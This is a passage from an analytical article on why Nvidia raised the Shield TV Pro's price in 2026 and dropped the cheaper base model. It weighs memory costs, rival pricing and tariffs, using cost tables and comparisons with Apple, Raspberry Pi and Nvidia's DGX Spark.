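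*Nvidia comments on future of Nvidia Shield TV* (Brecher, 2026) reports, however, that Andrew Bell, Nvidia's head of hardware engineering, told Ars Technica in early 2026 that sales were stable and that Nvidia had no intention of ending production. BGR's *Nvidia Might Have Quietly Killed One Of The Best Android Streaming Boxes* quotes Bell as ruling out an end to production "any time soon". Nvidia was also apparently testing hardware for a new model. Bell wanted it to have better support for modern video formats and a smaller Netflix button on the remote.

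These assurances deserve only moderate weight. Bell gave them before much of the rise in memory prices, and Nvidia discontinued one of its two models later that year. A company also has little reason to announce the end of a product it is still trying to sell.

Nvidia's behaviour is better evidence that it was passing on a cost. Brecher says the Pro had been running short for months and Nvidia raised the price so it could make more. If Nvidia had been trying to earn as much as possible from its last units, it would have raised the price when they first became scarce, instead of letting them sell for $199.99.

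Nvidia has also raised prices on products it doesn't want to abandon. Olšan notes that it had recently raised the price of the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work. A cut-down version with 64 GB of memory now costs more than the original 128 GB version did. Expensive memory seems to be the reason, so there is less need to explain the Shield's price rise by a special plan for that product.

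#### Few substitutes, and rivals that had already raised their prices

Simons pointed out that people who use the Shield for emulators or a large film collection have few good alternatives. Nvidia can therefore charge them more without losing many of them. This explains why the Shield is expensive but not why its price went up in 2026, because buyers also had few alternatives in 2024, when Nvidia charged $199.99.

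The prices of the alternatives changed in 2026. In the spring, the Shield TV Pro cost $51 more than the more expensive Apple TV model. After Apple's increase in June it cost $49 less, and after Nvidia's increase it again cost $51 more. The Shield cost twice as much as Google's TV Streamer before either price changed, and it costs twice as much now.

These matches could be a coincidence, since companies like round prices, but they are also what one would expect if Nvidia prices the Shield as a premium box, some way above its rivals. If so, its rivals' increases gave it room to add $100 when it might otherwise have added $60 or $70. Memory prices would still be behind much of the rise, by raising both Nvidia's own costs and its competitors' prices.

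#### Tariffs

American tariffs were still adding to the cost of imported electronics in 2026. Nintendo included the tariff rates in force at the end of March in its forecast, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that tariffs and memory prices had both hurt the company's results. A tariff also adds to any increase in memory costs. At a rate of 10%, a box worth $190 at the border would incur a $19 tariff, $6 of it due to a $60 increase in memory costs.

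Tariffs are a poor explanation for a rise in the autumn of 2026, however. AisleGopher, a price-tracking site, followed the Shield TV Pro at Walmart from December 2022 to June 2026 and never recorded Walmart itself charging more than $199.99. Nvidia and Walmart therefore did not raise the price in response to the 2025 tariffs. By 2026, some importers were receiving tariff refunds. Nintendo's *Financial Results Explanatory Material* (2026) recorded refunds that reduced the company's costs by about $300 million in the quarter from April to June.

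The 50% rise that Brecher found in Germany is also evidence against tariffs as the main cause, since boxes shipped there don't incur American tariffs. The unchanged French price weakens this evidence. Nvidia did not mention tariffs in its published explanation, although "the cost of components" could include tariffs on imported parts. Tariffs may account for a few dollars of the $100 rise.

### Could Nvidia have absorbed the cost?

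Simons and TechRadar mocked Nvidia's AI business, but their serious complaint is that a company this rich could have absorbed the cost itself.

Nvidia could afford to keep the old price. If it sells 200,000 Shields a year, which is only a guess, absorbing $80 on each would cost $16 million. Its AI business brings in well over $100 billion a year. According to Simons, Nvidia "has to" pass on the costs to keep its margin, but keeping that margin was Nvidia's choice.

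Large companies rarely use the profits from one product to hold down the price of another unless they expect something in return. Nintendo sells games to people who buy its consoles, and Amazon, Roku and Google can show advertisements to people who buy their players. Nvidia earns something from Shield owners who subscribe to GeForce Now, but someone who uses the box to watch films from a hard drive pays Nvidia nothing after buying it, while Nvidia keeps paying for software updates.

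Apple, which is also extremely rich, made a similar choice. According to Fortune (2026), it raised Mac prices by 15% to 20% and iPad prices by 15% to 25%, but didn't change the price of the iPhone, which brings in half its revenue. The Apple TV's price rose by 54% or 67%. Apple evidently absorbed costs where it had the most sales to lose. The Shield matters even less to Nvidia than the Apple TV does to Apple.

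The complaint is stronger in one respect, because Nvidia already makes an exception for the Shield. Bell has admitted that Nvidia built it partly for its own staff, and the company has provided free updates for more than ten years, which is hard to justify by the profits on such a small product. Nvidia could have made another exception and sold the Shield at cost for a year or two. Whether it should have is a question of fairness, which does not affect how much the memory cost.

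### Why the price rose in October

Nvidia's costs must have started rising long before October, since at DDR4 prices 3 GB of DRAM already cost $43 more by April. Its rivals all raised their prices before Nvidia did.

The most likely reason for the delay is that Nvidia, like Nintendo, was still using up boxes or memory chips from before the worst of the shortage. Stocks were low in the summer, which suggests that this supply was nearly gone by the autumn, when Nvidia had to decide whether to build more at the new cost. By contrast, Raspberry Pi, which makes boards continuously, had to raise its prices repeatedly.

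Raspberry Pi raised the price of its 2 GB boards at about the same time as Nvidia raised the Shield's. It had first accepted lower margins, according to heise's *Raspberry Pi is struggling with memory prices*, and then raised the prices of some 4 GB and 8 GB products in the autumn of 2025. In April 2026 it raised the prices of boards with more memory but held the price of its 2 GB boards. On 1 October, one day before the press noticed the Shield's new price, Upton (2026) announced in *Price increases for 2GB Raspberry Pi 4 and Raspberry Pi 5* that holding the 2 GB price had become "unsustainable" and raised it by $12.50. A company can absorb the extra cost of 2 or 3 GB for longer than that of 16 GB, but by autumn 2026 the cost of even small amounts had become a problem.

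Nvidia's expectations about future memory costs may also have mattered. Furukawa said in May that Nintendo raised its price because it expected higher costs to last, and that it could have kept the price if it had thought they were temporary. Early in 2026 Nvidia could have hoped that memory costs would fall, but by the autumn forecasters expected DRAM prices to keep rising into 2027. A company that wants to change a price only once would also allow for future cost increases, which could explain part of the gap between the $100 rise and the current cost of the memory.

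Price rises can also help a company obtain memory. Raspberry Pi raised its prices at the end of 2025 and expected the extra money to help it secure supplies in a tighter market. The same reasoning would apply if Nvidia wanted to make more Shields. If so, the box should be easy to find at $299.99 during 2027. If it sells out again and stays sold out, Olšan's suspicion about the last stock will be much more plausible than it is now.

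## Why the cheaper Shield TV was dropped

The base Shield TV sold out in the spring of 2026 and was never restocked, but Nvidia did not confirm until October that it had discontinued the model. Memory prices probably determined the timing, but they don't explain why Nvidia dropped the base model instead of the Pro, because the Pro's memory costs rose more, even as a share of its price.

### How the model disappeared

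At the end of January, Android Authority's *NVIDIA teases what upgrades we might get from a next-gen Shield TV* (2026) said Nvidia was happy to keep selling its existing Shield models. In early April, Amazon stopped stocking the base model consistently. By July, Best Buy and Newegg had none and B&H Photo had marked it "discontinued", according to Android Authority's *The base NVIDIA Shield TV may have quietly reached the end* (2026), which credits the streaming-device site AFTVnews with noticing. Nvidia had also stopped selling the model directly. Its website linked to seven retailers, but 9to5Google's *Nvidia Shield TV (2019) appears to have been quietly discontinued, maybe* reported that all of them were out of stock or offered only used and third-party units.

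AFTVnews also noticed that Amazon had cut the price of the Shield remote, which had rarely been discounted in six years. The discount was only weak evidence of a clearance, because the Pro comes with the same remote.

B&H's "discontinued" label was not much more reliable. The shop had put the same label on the Pro in 2020, less than a year after its launch, when the pandemic had interrupted production. Nvidia told customers then that some retailers list a product as discontinued when they have no delivery date. "Rest assured, the device has not been discontinued," it added, according to 9to5Google.

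In a statement quoted in Android Authority's *NVIDIA clarifies why you can't find a Shield TV anywhere* (11 July 2026), Nvidia said the base model was "largely out of stock due to demand" and gave no news about future availability. Nvidia had denied the rumour outright in 2020, so its failure to do so this time was the best sign that the model was finished.

The July statement did not mention memory, although Nvidia could easily have blamed component costs, because Apple had raised the price of the Apple TV two weeks earlier. This omission counts only slightly against the memory explanation, since blaming memory for the loss of one Shield would have led to immediate questions about the price of the other. Demand is an incomplete explanation, because strong sales can empty shelves for a few weeks, but shelves stay empty for three months only if the manufacturer isn't sending more stock.

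Olšan reports that Nvidia confirmed the end of the base model to Ars Technica in October. TechRadar's *The Nvidia Shield Pro is getting a 50% price hike* and Jin's *Shield TV — всё* (2026), which relies on the Chinese site ITHome, both extend the memory explanation to this model. Neither quotes Nvidia giving that reason for this model in particular.

### What memory added to a $149.99 box

The contract price of DDR4, the usual stand-in for the Shield's memory, rose by about $26 per gigabyte between April 2025 and October 2026. The base model has 2 GB, so its DRAM would have cost about $52 more. Adding that to the model's $149.99 price gives about $202, slightly more than the Pro had cost until then.

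The DDR4 estimate is the highest available, and Nvidia must have made its decision well before October. The table shows both models' extra DRAM cost under other assumptions.

| DRAM price assumed | Base model, extra cost | Share of $149.99 | Base price with that cost added | Pro, extra cost | Share of $199.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4, October 2026 | $52 | 35% | $202 | $78 | 39% |
| DDR4, April 2026 | $29 | 19% | $179 | $43 | 22% |
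| LPDDR4X estimate, third quarter of 2026 | $33 | 22% | $183 | $50 | 25% |
| Half the DDR4 price, October 2026 | $26 | 17% | $176 | $39 | 19% |

The base model's 8 GB of flash would have added about $5 if it was the common TLC type, or $12 to $15 if it was the scarcer MLC. The likely total for flash and DRAM is $30 to $50, based on the two LPDDR4X-like DRAM estimates at the bottom of the table.

The timing fits the memory shortage as a cause. Ordinary DRAM almost doubled in price in the first quarter of 2026, the largest quarterly rise of the shortage, and the base model began to disappear from Amazon just afterwards. Boxes take weeks to reach shops and sell, so Nvidia may have stopped production during that quarter or earlier.

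#### Why cheap products suffer most

A gigabyte of memory costs about the same whether it goes into a cheap device or an expensive one. An extra $52 is 35% of the price of a $149.99 box but 5% of the price of a $1,000 phone. Expensive devices usually have more memory, but not in proportion to their price. If DRAM rises by $15 per gigabyte, a $120 phone with 4 GB costs $60 more to make, which is half its price. A $1,000 phone with 12 GB costs $180 more to make, which is 18% of its price.

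This rule does not apply to the two Shields. The base model had two-thirds of the Pro's DRAM and half its flash, but sold for three-quarters of the price. In every row of the table, the extra cost is a smaller percentage of the base model's price than of the Pro's. Memory costs alone would have given Nvidia slightly more reason to drop the Pro than the base model.

Nvidia also had to consider whether customers would pay more for the base model. Unlike the Pro's typical buyers, people who only want to stream video have many alternatives, and 9to5Google thought the base model was hard to sell even at $149. In July, Google's TV Streamer cost $99 and Walmart's Onn 4K Pro cost $59, and both had newer hardware.

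Google later raised its price to $149.99, which would have let Nvidia charge somewhat more. But at $202, the base Shield would have cost $3 more than the cheaper Apple TV model, which by most accounts has twice as much DRAM. With the same 50% increase as the Pro, the base Shield would have cost $225.

Other companies kept selling cheap devices with more memory than the base Shield. Google's $149.99 box has 4 GB, and Raspberry Pi's price increases in 2026 added only $22.50 to its 2 GB board. The same increase would have raised the base Shield's price to about $172. Higher memory prices therefore made the model less attractive to produce, but not impossible.

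### Other reasons to drop it

#### Weaker sales than the Pro

Nvidia does not publish sales figures for either model. Android Authority considered the Pro more popular, partly because it had much better customer reviews, though reviews measure satisfaction rather than sales. A stronger argument is that the base model had no USB ports for an external disk, and 9to5Google wrote that most people who wanted a Shield wanted the Pro's extra ports and functions.

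In early 2026, Nvidia's Andrew Bell said the 2019 Shield was still selling well, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia Shield TV software updates are going to keep coming*. The remark, as TechRadar reports it, does not distinguish between the two models, so the Pro could have accounted for most of those sales. The phrase "due to demand" does not prove that the base model was popular either, because ordinary demand would have sold it out if Nvidia had made only a small final batch.

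#### A simpler range

Android Authority also suggested that Nvidia might be simplifying its range, and BGR thought dropping the cheaper model could make the Pro easier to sustain. The Hungarian news item *Jelentősen drágul az NVIDIA Shield TV Pro* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) reports that Nvidia will focus only on the Pro from now on. It does not quote Nvidia, and the claim could be an inference from the cheaper model being dropped.

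Selling one model instead of two would save Nvidia some money. The cheaper, tube-shaped model needed its own case, circuit board and packaging, and Nvidia had to order separate memory for it and predict its sales. Nvidia still supports the tubes it has sold and has to test updates on them, so the savings on software will take longer.

A shortage of parts could also favour the Pro, depending on which part was scarce. Both models use the Tegra X1+, so if Nvidia had a limited number of these processors, each one would bring in $200 in a Pro at the old price and only $150 in a base model. But if DRAM was the limit, the base model brought in more per gigabyte, at $75 against the Pro's $67. This reversed only after the October rise, when the Pro began to bring in $100 per gigabyte.

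#### Parts that Nvidia could no longer buy

Nvidia may have been unable to buy the old memory for the base model, as happened with some of its Jetson computers. DRAM supply is a poor explanation, though, because Nvidia still makes the Pro, which almost certainly needs the same generation of DRAM. The base model's 2 GB is also easier to buy than the Pro's unusual 3 GB, since one 16 Gb chip or two 8 Gb chips would supply it.

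The flash is a more plausible problem, because manufacturers were abandoning low-capacity chips and the base model needed only 8 GB. But 64 Gb MLC chips, which hold 8 GB, were still on the spot market in March. Nvidia could probably also have used the Pro's 16 GB storage package without much redesign, so a shortage of 8 GB chips would have made the base model more expensive to build rather than impossible.

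Nvidia most likely dropped the base model because expensive memory left little profit at $149.99, and it did not expect enough people to buy the device at $180 or more. Memory prices rose shortly before the model disappeared. Its other disadvantages were not new, and Nvidia had sold it for more than six years even though it had fewer ports than the Pro and faced cheaper competitors.

### How other makers treated their cheapest products

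Phone makers faced the same choice a year earlier. In July 2025, TrendForce reported that higher LPDDR4X prices were forcing some brands, which it did not name, to leave the budget market. To use newer DRAM in their cheapest phones, these brands would often have had to replace the 4G processor with a more expensive 5G one.

Those brands left the low end of the market before the worst of the AI memory shortage, so expensive memory can push companies out of it even when AI is not the main cause.

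Nvidia responded differently with its DGX Spark desktop computer, which launched at $3,999 with 128 GB of LPDDR5X. In February 2026, Nvidia raised the price to $4,699, citing industry-wide limits on memory supply (Gavois, 2026, *Le DGX Spark descend à 64 Go*). Buyers could still find one for close to the original price in September (Funk, 2026, *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*).

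On 2 October, the day the press noticed the Shield's new price, Nvidia announced a 64 GB version of its DGX Spark for $4,999. That was $1,000 more than the 128 GB version had cost at launch, though the 128 GB version now cost $6,995. Gavois found it odd that Nvidia advertised the smaller version as giving developers more possibilities, since the size of the AI model that the machine can run depends on its memory. According to Nvidia's *DGX Spark* product page, only partner manufacturers sell the 64 GB version.

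The DGX Spark, another Nvidia product, also provides a check on the estimate for the base Shield. The price of the 128 GB version has risen by $2,996 since launch, or about $23 per gigabyte of DRAM. At that rate, the base Shield's 2 GB would have added $47 to its price, taking it to $197, close to the $202 from the DDR4 calculation. However, the two machines are very different, and the DGX Spark's increase also covers the flash in its much larger drive.

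Nvidia could make a cheaper DGX Spark by removing memory because the machine had so much. The 64 GB version costs $1,996 less than the 128 GB one, though part of the saving may come from storage, which The Register reported Nvidia had also halved. The base Shield was already the low-memory model, with 2 GB of DRAM compared with the Pro's 3 GB. That difference saved Nvidia $27.50 at October's DDR4 price, and a modern Android TV box with less than 2 GB would be hard to sell at any price.

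### What buyers lost

The cheapest new Shield now costs $299.99, twice the previous $149.99. Before 2019 the range started at $199.99, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia unveils a smaller, cheaper, more powerful Shield TV set-top box*, so the base model had cut the starting price by $50. Dropping it reversed that cut, and the Pro's price rise added another $100.

From April, customers could rarely find the base model, but BGR reported in July that the Pro was still readily available for $199. Many customers therefore had to pay $50 more for a Shield months before Nvidia announced the Pro's price rise. Some probably bought the Pro instead, which may have contributed to the low Pro stocks that Ars Technica described later in the year.

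The cheapest Shield now costs $299.99, twice the $149.99 price of the discontinued base model, but it is a different product. The Pro has USB ports, another gigabyte of DRAM and twice the storage. Someone who only wants to watch Netflix has little use for these extras and is likely to choose one of the cheaper boxes Simons recommends, from Google or Walmart. Google's now costs the same as the base Shield did.

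These buyers mainly give up Nvidia's long run of software updates, which people who already own a tube should keep receiving. Bell recalled asking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how long the company should support the Shield. TechRadar reports that Huang answered, "For as long as we shall live."
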